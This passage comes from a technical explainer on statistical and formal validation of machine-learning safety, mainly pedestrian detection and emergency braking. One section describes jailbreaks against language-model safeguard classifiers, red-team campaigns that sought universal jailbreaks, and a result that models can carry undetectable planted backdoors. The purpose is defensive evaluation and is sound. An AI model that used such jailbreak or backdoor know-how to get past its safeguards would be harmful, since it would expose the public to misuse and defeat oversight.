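Nearly all these methods need a simulator, at least for the traffic, and they estimate the failure rate in the simulated world. When Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, they mean that it matches, on average, the crash rate in their simulated natural traffic. Their simulation varies the moving vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather. The real car on the track met only virtual vehicles, so its crash rate could not show how well its sensors detect physical ones.

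A failure rate estimated in simulation can be wrong because the simulator has the wrong mix of situations. If people with umbrellas are ten times as common on the road as in the simulator, the estimated rate of umbrella failures will be ten times too low, no matter how many simulations the developers run. They can check the mix against recorded driving without waiting for crashes. Stanford University's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, a course on these methods, therefore covers fitting and validating the simulation model before it covers falsification and failure probabilities.

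The car may also respond differently to simulated images. If the simulated and real encounters follow the same mix, then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of encounters in which only the real car fails

To rely on a simulated rate of 1 in a million, developers therefore have to show that the last term is about as small. Showing this by direct comparison would take roughly 3 million real encounters without such a failure, which is the testing they hoped to avoid.

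Developers can check the dangerous situations with far less testing. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will hit a mannequin in 10% of a set of difficult scenarios. If developers stage 100 of them on a track and the car hits the mannequin in 10, the true rate for those scenarios is between about 5% and 18%, at 95% confidence, so the prediction is probably right to within a factor of two. Combining this rate with how often such scenarios occur on the road gives a fairly well-supported estimate of their contribution to the failure rate.

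Situations that the simulator classes as safe are harder to check, because there are many of them and the real car may fail in very few. The Honda and the Mazda that did not slow for reflective strips might have passed many simulated tests in which nobody wore them. Developers can use some of their track time to test apparently easy scenarios with clothes and objects that the simulator lacks. Even one collision there would reveal a failure that more runs in the same simulator could not.

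## Claims about the worst case

The methods described so far estimate how often a car fails, but some safety claims allow no failures. If a developer claims that no clothing can hide a pedestrian from the car, a single outfit that does so refutes the claim, however rarely anyone wears it.

### Three kinds of claim

A developer could make any of these claims about pedestrian braking:

- An average claim: the car fails to brake in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters overall.
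- A per-condition claim: it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters in each listed condition, such as rain at night.
- A worst-case claim: it never fails in any situation within a stated set.

Random tests can support an average claim and, if developers repeat them in each condition, a per-condition claim. They cannot establish a worst-case claim, because n tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is never zero. If exactly one input in a billion causes a failure, 30,000 random tests have a 99.997% chance of missing it. Testing every input would show whether any of them causes a failure, but even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions.

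One failing input in a billion injures few people if inputs arrive more or less at random, as they do for most road hazards. Pedestrians, for example, don't choose their clothes to fool a detector. The same failure is much more dangerous when somebody is looking for it, and the builder of a model can even plant it deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain targeted failures that ordinary testing will not reveal.

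### Safeguards on language models

Users of a language model write its inputs, and a few of them want it to fail. Besides training models to refuse dangerous requests, some developers add classifiers, separate learned components that check conversations and block harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past these safeguards.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained two classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. One checks what the user sends. The other scores the model's answer as it appears and stops it if the score crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

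As with braking, the classifiers can also fail by acting when they shouldn't, in this case by blocking harmless requests. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

The 4.4% success rate is an average over a fixed list of prompts. Someone who drew prompts independently at random from that list would have a 36% chance of at least one success in 10 tries and a 99% chance in 100. Real attackers don't draw at random. They may keep trying variations of an idea that never works, or learn from each refusal and succeed much more than 4.4% of the time. Extrapolating from the most successful test prompts doesn't remove this problem.

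One success may not help an attacker much, though. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert would need detailed, reliable answers to most of the many questions that arise in making a weapon. They therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field and so effectively give the attacker a model without safeguards.

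To look for one, they invited 405 people to attack an early prototype (a practice known as red teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for success, which meant obtaining answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

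One participant at first seemed to have succeeded, but the researchers traced this to a fault in the software around the classifiers. A real attacker could have used the same fault, and a test of the classifiers alone would have missed it. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the test result does not carry over directly to a version people would want to use.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automated grader gave participants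 quick feedback and the company did not repair the classifiers during the week.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) describes a redesigned system. Its first stage takes little compute and uses the model's internal activations to screen every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to stronger classifiers that process both the request and the answer. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it adds about 1% to the compute used. Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) report that outside testers, including the UK and US governments' AI institutes, also attacked various versions.

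If every hour of red teaming had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the zero-failure bound, or its one-failure version, would give these limits:

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | Over 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| 2026 version | 1,700 | 0 | 1 per 570 hours |

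The jailbreak in the public demonstration therefore did not contradict the earlier result, since 3,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate of one success every 3,700 hours. The 2026 version may well be harder to break, and Anthropic reports that it had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company has tested. But the absence of a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence that it is harder to break. If the new version were as easy to break as the demonstration system, 1,700 hours would still have a 63% chance of producing none.

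The chance per hour is probably not constant either. All four successes in the demonstration came on the last two days, which would have had less than a 1% chance of happening if each success had been equally likely on any day. Participants presumably built on what they had learned, although a cash prize announced on the third day may also have increased their efforts. They spent an average of about 11 hours each, and many short attempts may be a poor guide to what one person could do in several months.

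People can also share jailbreaks. Failing to detect one pedestrian doesn't make the next one harder for the car to detect, but a published universal jailbreak could raise the attack success rate from nearly zero to nearly one for everyone who reads it.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A developer who can't rule out jailbreaks can instead argue that finding one takes more effort than most would-be attackers will spend. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through this argument for a hypothetical developer. The attackers in their example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The method goes as follows:

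1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A paid red team tries to get the requests answered. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards.
3. A separate test measures how long it takes to get around an account ban, and the developer adds this time for every ban a red-team member would have received.
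4. An "uplift model" turns the extra time into a change in risk.

The uplift model calculates the expected harm per year as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. Safeguards work by delaying success. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days in total to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success that they would reach in r/Q days without safeguards then takes them r/Q + E(r) days.

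In this invented example, there are 100 attempts a year. An attacker needs answers to 200 requests, makes 10 a day, and loses half a day per request to the safeguards. Anyone who keeps going long enough has a 1% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 30% | 0.3 |
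| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 2% | 0.02 |

The assistant adds 0.015 successes a year with safeguards and 0.295 without them. Multiplying by D gives the added harm, which the developer compares with a limit set in advance.

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the delay disappears and the risk rises towards the middle row. Clymer and colleagues simulated this, and with their example figures the risk took three months to exceed the limit because each attempt takes a long time. The developer they describe therefore keeps the red team working after release and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be too long for harms that an attacker could achieve in days. It may also be too long in the invented example, where an attacker could finish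 an attempt in 20 days.

The model depends on six assumptions, some of which its designers admit are false, though they think developers can make all of them conservative. One is that attempts are independent. This fails if an attacker finds a jailbreak and shares it, because the risk then depends on the fastest attacker rather than the typical one. The proposal partly deals with this by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. It also requires red-team members to be more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for.

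Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The number of attempts per year, for example, is largely a matter of expert judgement. But a figure such as 1,700 hours has no clear meaning for safety until someone compares it with the time attackers would spend. The model makes that comparison explicit, so critics can dispute the individual numbers.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose staff co-wrote the example, asks developers for much the same thing. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as steps. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, a developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers and which harm they cover, and then describes the safeguards. Next, the developer evaluates the safeguards and responds to the results, including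 after release. Finally, the developer writes a safety case, an argument that all the evidence together supports the claim.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification means trying to prove that a network has some property for every input in a set. The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x, the brightness of a pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two neurons, A = max(0, 2x − 1) and B = max(0, 1 − x), and its output is A + B. We want to prove that the output is always at least 0.45. Bounding each neuron separately shows that A is at least 0 and B is at least 0.4, which only proves that the output is at least 0.4. The true minimum is 0.5, but this method misses it because A and B reach their lowest values at different inputs.

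Splitting the range solves the problem:

| Range of x | A at least | B at least | Output at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

These three lines cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of sampling could do. But the work can grow very quickly, because halving the range of one input doubles the number of pieces to check. Halving the ranges of 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Modern tools use tighter bounds and choose their splits carefully, but they still often reach a time limit before finishing.

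Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A typical property is that a handwritten-digit classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given image by no more than a set amount. A tool can prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

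The tools can themselves have bugs. Kaulen and colleagues note that the right answer is generally unknown in advance. When tools disagree, the judges accept that a property is false only if a tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly claimed a proof could therefore escape detection if no other tool found a counterexample. Despite considerable progress, Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

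"All inputs" in the digit example means all images very close to one image. For a pedestrian detector, a proof might cover every picture in which no pixel differs by more than 2% from a given photograph of a woman crossing the road. If she opens her umbrella, thousands of pixels change by much more than that, and the proof no longer applies. Developers could repeat the proof for 10,000 photographs, but they would still face the same statistical question as before, whether those photographs represent conditions on the road.

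A wider proof would need mathematical definitions of the inputs it covers and of a correct answer. Nobody has such a definition for "every image of a pedestrian" or for "an answer that helps somebody make a weapon".

### Learned barrier functions

Proofs can cover much more when a few numbers describe the situation. Consider a car approaching a stationary pedestrian, with d metres between them, a speed of v metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The car needs v²/16 metres to stop, so the room it has to spare is

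B = d − v²/16

As long as B is at least zero, the car can still stop in time. Under full braking, d and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v, so B stays constant. The car can therefore always keep B from becoming negative.

B is a control barrier function. Such a function must be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is not negative, some permitted action must keep it from falling faster than a set limit, such as a rate equal to its current value. A system that starts with B at or above zero can then stay safe indefinitely.

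For complicated systems, engineers often can't find such a formula, so they train a network to act as the barrier function and then try to prove that it meets both conditions. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states into small regions. For each region, they calculate bounds on the network's output, on how fast the output changes, and on the system's motion. If the bounds are too loose to determine whether the conditions hold, they split the region and try again.

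The conditions were proved for the whole state space in all six test problems. The easiest took 1.7 seconds and 1,432 regions, while the hardest took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions. An established solver needed more than ten minutes for the easiest problem and ran out of time on two others. The networks were small, with at most three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The hardest problem used one of the smaller networks, so network size wasn't the main obstacle there.

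Here "all inputs" means every state within fixed limits of position, speed and so on. This is far more useful than covering only the surroundings of one photograph, but the proof assumes that the equations of motion are right. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 19 metres instead of 12. The formula above would class a pedestrian 15 metres away as safe even though the car would hit her.

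The proof also assumes that the controller knows the true state. If the camera network doesn't detect the pedestrian, the car has no value of d to put into the formula. A barrier function can therefore support a claim about how the car brakes after it detects a pedestrian, but the claim that it detects pedestrians needs separate evidence.

### Reachable sets checked by sampling

Another approach is to calculate the set of all states from which a collision is unavoidable, called the backward reachable tube. States outside it are safe. The traditional calculation uses a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. A network can learn an approximation for larger systems, but some of the states it marks as safe may be unsafe.

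Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, check the learned set by sampling. They draw N random states from the supposedly safe set, simulate the system from each one under the learned controller, and count the number k that end in failure. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the set is at most ε if

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

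where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. If there are no failures, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which is the zero-failure bound again.

One of Lin and Bansal's examples has three cars that must avoid each other, described by nine numbers. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision, so with 90% confidence at most 0.021% of the set is unsafe. Because a computer can test so many states, much higher confidence raises this limit only slightly. They usually set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which gives a limit of about 0.026%. Allowing a few failures in the sample, rather than none, increased the volume of the set they could certify by about 45%.

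This guarantee is a claim about the average over a set of states. The 731 collisions are counterexamples to any claim that every state in the set is safe, even with confidence of 99.99% or more in the average. The failures may also cluster. If they all came from one kind of situation that made up 1% of the set, about 2% of those situations would end in a collision.

The simulation also assumes that all three cars follow the learned controller. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, so their figures do not cover a driver who swerves at the wrong moment.

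## Residual risk and the argument that it is acceptable

None of the tests and proofs described so far removes every failure. Residual risk is the risk that remains after developers apply their safety measures, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. Under ISO 21448, developers set an acceptance criterion for each hazard and derive a validation target, or pass mark, from it. They then have to argue that a car that meets the target also satisfies the criterion.

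### Choosing an acceptance criterion

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four principles from ISO 21448 for choosing a criterion. The Technical University of Darmstadt did the research with the car-parts supplier Continental, which also funded it.

| Principle | What it demands | Where the number comes from |
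|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Developers reduce the risk until reducing it further is no longer reasonably practicable | A study of what further measures could achieve |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | A new technology adds very little to the risk of death that people already face | Mortality statistics |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French) | A new system is no more dangerous than a comparable one already in use | The record of the existing system |
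| Positive risk balance | A system prevents more harm than it causes | An analysis of both |

The choice of principle can change the answer a great deal. To illustrate MEM, suppose that 2 in 10,000 people die each year in the age group with the lowest death rate, and that one technology is allowed to add up to a twentieth of that rate. The limit is then 1 death per 100,000 people per year, which is a small risk for each person but would permit 800 deaths a year in a country of 80 million.

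A positive risk balance is a poor acceptance criterion for missed pedestrians. An AEB system that never detected anybody and never braked would leave pedestrians no worse off than if the car had no AEB, unless drivers had come to rely on it. Detecting one pedestrian in a hundred would be enough to make the balance positive. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the similar example of a safety warning that often fails to appear but is still better than no warning.

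They therefore want developers to argue separately that the risk is below a fixed limit and that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The ALARP argument stops developers from settling for a poor network just because the limit is lenient. The fixed limit is needed because the best network that anyone can reasonably build may still be too dangerous to use.

### From human collisions to test kilometres

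ISO 21448 includes a worked example about unnecessary braking, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. The derivation goes as follows.

1. Drivers can't always prevent the rear-end collisions that unnecessary braking may cause, and these may injure someone, so the hazard needs an acceptance criterion.
2. The benchmark is human driving. AEB may brake unnecessarily no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.
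3. If all vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is B = M/A. Developers use a high estimate of M and a low estimate of A, which makes the limit stricter.
4. A safety factor κ₁, greater than 1, makes the limit stricter still. Another factor κ₂, less than 1, removes collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake.
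5. The number of unnecessary brakings in a test follows a Poisson distribution, which assumes that they happen independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre.
6. If A_H is the acceptable rate per kilometre and α the permitted chance that a car at the limit passes by luck, the car must drive −ln α / A_H kilometres without braking unnecessarily.

Step 6 is the zero-failure bound again. Betschinske and colleagues give no collision figures, so these inputs are invented. Suppose vehicles drive 500 billion km a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, one every 5 million km. If the driver in front braked without good reason in half of them, κ₂ is 0.5 and such collisions happen once every 10 million km. A safety factor of 2 doubles that distance, so AEB may brake unnecessarily at most once in 20 million km.

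| Confidence | −ln α | Failure-free distance |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.11 | 22 million km |
| 95% | 3.00 | 60 million km |
| 99% | 4.61 | 92 million km |

A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would take six years to cover 60 million km. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, but its example uses 67%, at which a car exactly at the limit has a one-in-three chance of passing. Betschinske and colleagues write that 99% confidence requires 4.6 times the distance of 67%, but their formula gives about 4.2.

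The benchmark is too strict because it counts every unnecessary braking as a collision, although often nobody is close behind. It is also too lenient because it assumes AEB prevents every human rear-end collision, which no system does. If AEB prevented only 40% of them, a positive risk balance would allow only 40% as many collisions from unnecessary braking, or one every 50 million km instead of every 20 million. Betschinske and colleagues suggest adding a factor for this.

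As with any test of this kind, developers also have to show that their routes cover the situations customers will meet.

### The chain from braking to injury

To avoid treating every braking as a collision, developers can estimate how often one leads to the other. ISO 21448 gives this formula:

A_H = R_HB × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. E (exposure) means that the circumstances could turn the behaviour into harm, for instance because another car is close behind. C means that nobody controls the situation in time, and S means that the result is as severe as the criterion specifies. Each P is the probability of the event before the bar, given the event after it.

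In the invented example, suppose another car is close behind in 20% of cases and its driver fails to stop in time in 10% of those. The criterion counts every collision, so the severity term is 1. One in 50 unnecessary brakings then causes a collision, so the criterion allows AEB to brake unnecessarily once in 400,000 km instead of once in 20 million km. The road test needed to show this with 95% confidence shrinks from 60 million km to 1.2 million km.

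With so much depending on the two percentages, it matters whether the formula is right. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, a talk from the German Aerospace Center, makes three criticisms of it. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448.)

She objects that the formula uses conditional probabilities incorrectly. The chance that the following driver stops in time, for example, depends on both how hard the car in front brakes and how close the cars are. A correct chain would keep every earlier event in the condition, so the third term would be P(C | E, HB) and the fourth P(S | C, E, HB). The published version is right only if the omitted events don't change these probabilities.

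Putze also doubts the claim, made in the standard's example, that field data already supply these probabilities. She points out that the formula assumes one hazardous behaviour for each harm. In her own example, sheets of ice lie on the roof of a truck. An automated car that does not recognise the danger may follow too closely and be hit by falling ice. The car may also swerve to avoid the ice and then hit a car in the next lane, roll over or collide with oncoming traffic. The total risk has to include all these routes to harm.

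Putze therefore proposes calculating a product for each combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E, which is the hazard together with a scenario in which it can cause harm. The products are then added up:

Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T) × P(S | H, E, B, T)

H is the harm and S its severity. By the chain rule of probability, each product is the probability that all five occur together. The sum equals the probability of harm of that severity if every harmful event belongs to exactly one combination. The sum is too high if combinations overlap, as "night" and "umbrella" do, because it includes some events twice, and too low if the developers have left out a triggering condition.

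The next table uses invented figures to show why the triggering condition matters. The braking rates in its two rows add up to 2.5 per million km, which equals the permitted rate of once in 400,000 km.

| Trigger | Brakings per million km | Car close behind | Its driver fails to stop | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign over a motorway | 2.0 | 50% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Metal plate in a city street | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0.01 |

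The total is 0.31 collisions per million km, about six times the acceptable 0.05, so the car would fail the criterion even though it would pass the test. The developers took their 20% and 10% from average driving, but this car brakes mostly on motorways, where people follow closely at high speed.

The sum is harder to estimate than the standard's formula. According to Putze's comparison of data sources, both test tracks and simulation can supply the probability of hazardous behaviour once the triggering condition is present, and the probability and severity of harm. Recorded traffic is best for exposure. None of the three supplies P(T), the frequency of the triggering condition. That seems too pessimistic for darkness, whose frequency anyone can measure from recorded drives, but fair for a condition nobody has labelled, such as an umbrella hiding a pedestrian's head.

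The probabilities can also change with the system. Betschinske and colleagues note that a self-driving car continuously influences which situations it gets into, so values measured with human drivers may not apply to it.

### Ways to shorten the road test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance a road test requires. The table summarises how each would work and what its main difficulty is.

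| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Break harm into a chain | Permits more hazardous behaviour, because little of it causes harm | Ignored dependencies between the steps |
| Break the behaviour into a chain | Counts a more frequent precursor | The link between precursor and behaviour may change with the system |
| Redundant channels | Gives each channel an easier target | Failures that the channels share |
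| Lower confidence or safety factors | Accepts more uncertainty | Looks like negligence without a good reason |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates results as they arrive | Rarely reduces the minimum distance |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts knowledge from earlier systems | No agreed way to express that knowledge |
| High-yield routes | Sends cars where failures are likelier | No demonstrated correction for the choice of route |
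| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Depends on how developers measure nearness |
| Reused recordings | Replays old drives through new software | Unproven if the sensors have changed |
| Scenario-based testing | Replaces distance with selected situations | No accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

They conclude that every approach has missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace road testing. They call their individual ratings subjective. They also found very few detailed worked examples in the literature, so some approaches may work better or worse in practice than on paper.

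Breaking the behaviour into a chain of events is one of the approaches considered most worth researching. Before automatic emergency braking activates unnecessarily, it must wrongly predict a collision, and most wrong predictions never lead to braking. The rate of unnecessary braking is therefore the rate of wrong predictions multiplied by the share that lead to braking, and developers can measure these two quantities separately. If the first estimate has an error probability of α₁ and the second α₂, the combined result holds with a confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂).

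Suppose developers replay 7,400 independent wrong predictions, recorded from an earlier car, through the new software, and it never brakes in response. They can then be 97.5% confident that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 wrong predictions leads to braking. At that rate, the new car can make one wrong prediction every 10,000 km and still meet the limit of one unnecessary braking in 20 million km. If it makes one only every 20,000 km, a road test of about 200,000 km could be enough to show, again with 97.5% confidence, that it makes no more than one every 10,000 km. Testing the unnecessary braking rate directly would require 60 million km.

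This approach reduces test driving only because it reuses old recordings. At one wrong prediction every 10,000 km, recording 7,400 new ones would take 74 million km of driving, more than the original test. Developers must also show that the old car's wrong predictions resemble the new car's, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to do that.

Sequential testing lets developers continue after a failure, whereas an ordinary test planned for no failures normally has to start again if one occurs. But to make a sequential test's minimum distance shorter than the ordinary test's at 99% confidence, developers would have to accept that even a car that met the stricter alternative they chose would fail the test more than 92% of the time.

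A Bayesian calculation can shorten the test without any new knowledge about the car. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives extra weight to rates near zero, reduces the 95% target in the example from 60 million km to about 38 million. Betschinske and colleagues argue that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. They recommend a flat prior, which gives the original 60 million km, until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

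### Assembling the assurance case

Even a completed road test covers only part of what a developer needs to show. An assurance case combines it with other evidence in a structured argument. The argument breaks the main safety claim into narrower claims that together imply it. Each narrower claim comes with evidence and the assumptions under which that evidence supports it. A good case also includes counter-arguments, which are reasons why a claim might be false even if the evidence for it is accurate.

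*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) organises the evidence by tracing a failure from its origin. Suppose the training data contain few people with umbrellas, so the network is poor at recognising partly hidden people and misses a woman carrying an umbrella. This error becomes a safety-related failure only if nothing later in the system, such as a comparison with radar, compensates for it.

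Burton distinguishes four kinds of evidence, which apply at different points along this path:

- Direct measurements of how often the whole learned system fails.
- Tests of particular weaknesses in the network, such as whether its errors cluster in consecutive frames.
- Measurements of the share of errors that other parts of the system catch during operation.
- Evidence that changes to the training data, the network or the ODD have reduced a weakness.

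Burton starts from a requirement that the network's output meet certain guarantees for every input that satisfies stated assumptions. Nobody can prove this for a realistic pedestrian detector, so he instead requires that the guarantees hold with at least a minimum probability. The actual probability depends on how often each input occurs in the operational design domain, which nobody knows exactly. He concludes that any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation.

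Developers therefore have to infer the real failure rate from results that don't strictly imply it. Burton calls this a "leap of faith" and wants evidence that makes it as small as possible. A radar check helps only if developers have measured how many of the network's misses of each kind it catches. If the evidence is still unconvincing, they change the design and repeat the cycle. Burton expects many applications will never have a convincing case unless their developers also narrow the conditions of use or accept that the function will sometimes be unavailable.

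Kläs and colleagues turn a similar collection of evidence into a calculation. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs in Germany. It fails when it misses a sign without warning that it might be wrong. The target is to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.2%. To meet this target on 100,000 representative, correctly labelled test images of stop signs, the network must miss fewer than 149.

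They then drop the ideal assumptions one at a time. After each change, the test must show that the miss rate is no higher than the value in the right-hand column.

| Change to the argument | Limit for the test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the ODD, and all of them count as failures | 0.15% |
| The system detects at least 30% of its own misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects nearly all use outside Germany, which is half of all use outside the ODD | 0.25% |
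| 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label hides a failure | 0.15% |

The 30% comes from a test in which the system detected 85 of about 200 misses. That is 42.5%, but the sample is small, so the calculation uses the lower limit of the confidence interval. Kläs and colleagues still give the final result a confidence of 99.99%, although combining two estimates at that level guarantees only 99.98%.

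Wrong labels can matter more than the details of the test. With everything else unchanged, a label error rate of 0.1% reduces the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64. Comparing labels from several annotators gives an estimate of the error rate, but that estimate leaves out signs or pedestrians that all of them overlooked.

The 0.05% for use outside the ODD is partly expert judgement. If the true figure were 0.2% and the car detected none of it, this term alone would use up the whole target, and even a perfect network would fail to meet it. Kläs and colleagues recommend more advanced detectors, which look for images that differ from the training data, as a last line of defence. But they advise against counting these detectors in the calculation, because nobody has a representative collection of everything outside the ODD on which to test them.

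### Objections and replies

Multiplying uncertain estimates can produce a number that looks much more exact than it is. In the unnecessary braking example, if the 20% and the 10% could each be wrong by a factor of two, the permitted rate could be anywhere from once in 100,000 km to once in 1.6 million km. Betschinske and colleagues acknowledge that the terms in the chain have no confidence levels. They think this may be acceptable because many established benchmarks have none either, but say that including them would strengthen the argument.

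Developers can answer much of this objection by using the pessimistic end of each range. With a limit of once in 1.6 million km, the test would take 4.8 million km, which is still far less than 60 million km. Critics can also see which estimates to challenge if developers write them down. If an engineer says only that the risk is "very low", nobody can check the estimates behind that judgment.

Confirmation bias is harder to deal with. The people who write an assurance case usually work for the company that wants to sell the car, and they are looking for evidence that it is safe. A neat diagram of claims can make weak evidence seem stronger. Developers can reduce the bias by fixing the targets before testing and paying somebody else to write the counter-arguments. Publishing the case also helps, because outsiders can compare the requirements with the results and spot changes such as SMIRK's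 loosened limit on repeated misses. But few companies publish their assurance cases in full, and a reviewer paid by the developer may not be very independent.

A benchmark can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose a more sensitive AEB setting prevents 60 injuries to pedestrians a year but causes 40 to motorcyclists and drivers behind. Total injuries fall by 20, but the motorcyclists are worse off and had no say. Comparison with the average human driver has a related problem. That average includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so a car could match it and still be more dangerous than a sober driver.

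Developers can reply by setting a separate limit for each group, which is consistent with MEM's limit on the risk to individuals. Separate limits would at least make the transfer of risk visible, but neither they nor better data can settle how much risk a motorcyclist should accept for a pedestrian's benefit. Betschinske and colleagues explicitly leave out the social and ethical question of how to choose the safety factors and the confidence level. Somebody has to answer it before the calculation can begin, and it seems wrong to leave that to the manufacturer alone.

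### A specimen argument for missed pedestrians at night

The following case is invented and much shorter than a real one would be.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets at night, dry or raining, at 10 to 60 km/h, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Acceptance criterion | The previous model failed in 1 in 5,000 encounters, and the new one must at least halve that rate |
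| Evidence from testing | The car braked in all of 50,000 independent encounters, so its failure rate is at most 0.6 in 10,000, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence from searching | A search in simulation found that the network missed people in reflective strips. Developers retrained it before the 50,000 encounters, and a second search found no failures |
| Allowance for use outside the ODD | Engineers estimate that 0.1 in 10,000 encounters happen in fog or snow, and count them all as failures |
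| Allowance for wrong labels | Engineers estimate that the network and the annotators both overlooked a pedestrian in 0.1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Assumptions | The tests have the same mix of streets, weather and clothing as the road, and the software stays the same |
| Counter-argument | Drivers who trust AEB may watch the road less |

The three rates add up to 0.8 in 10,000, which is within the limit. If the assumptions hold and the engineers' estimates are right, the evidence supports the claim as an average over night-time driving in the city.

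The test result does not support the same limit on unlit streets. Only 5,000 of the encounters took place there, and 5,000 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 6 in 10,000. The two allowances also lack direct support, so the 95% confidence applies to the test result and not to the total. Confirming just one allowance by testing would take about 300,000 encounters.

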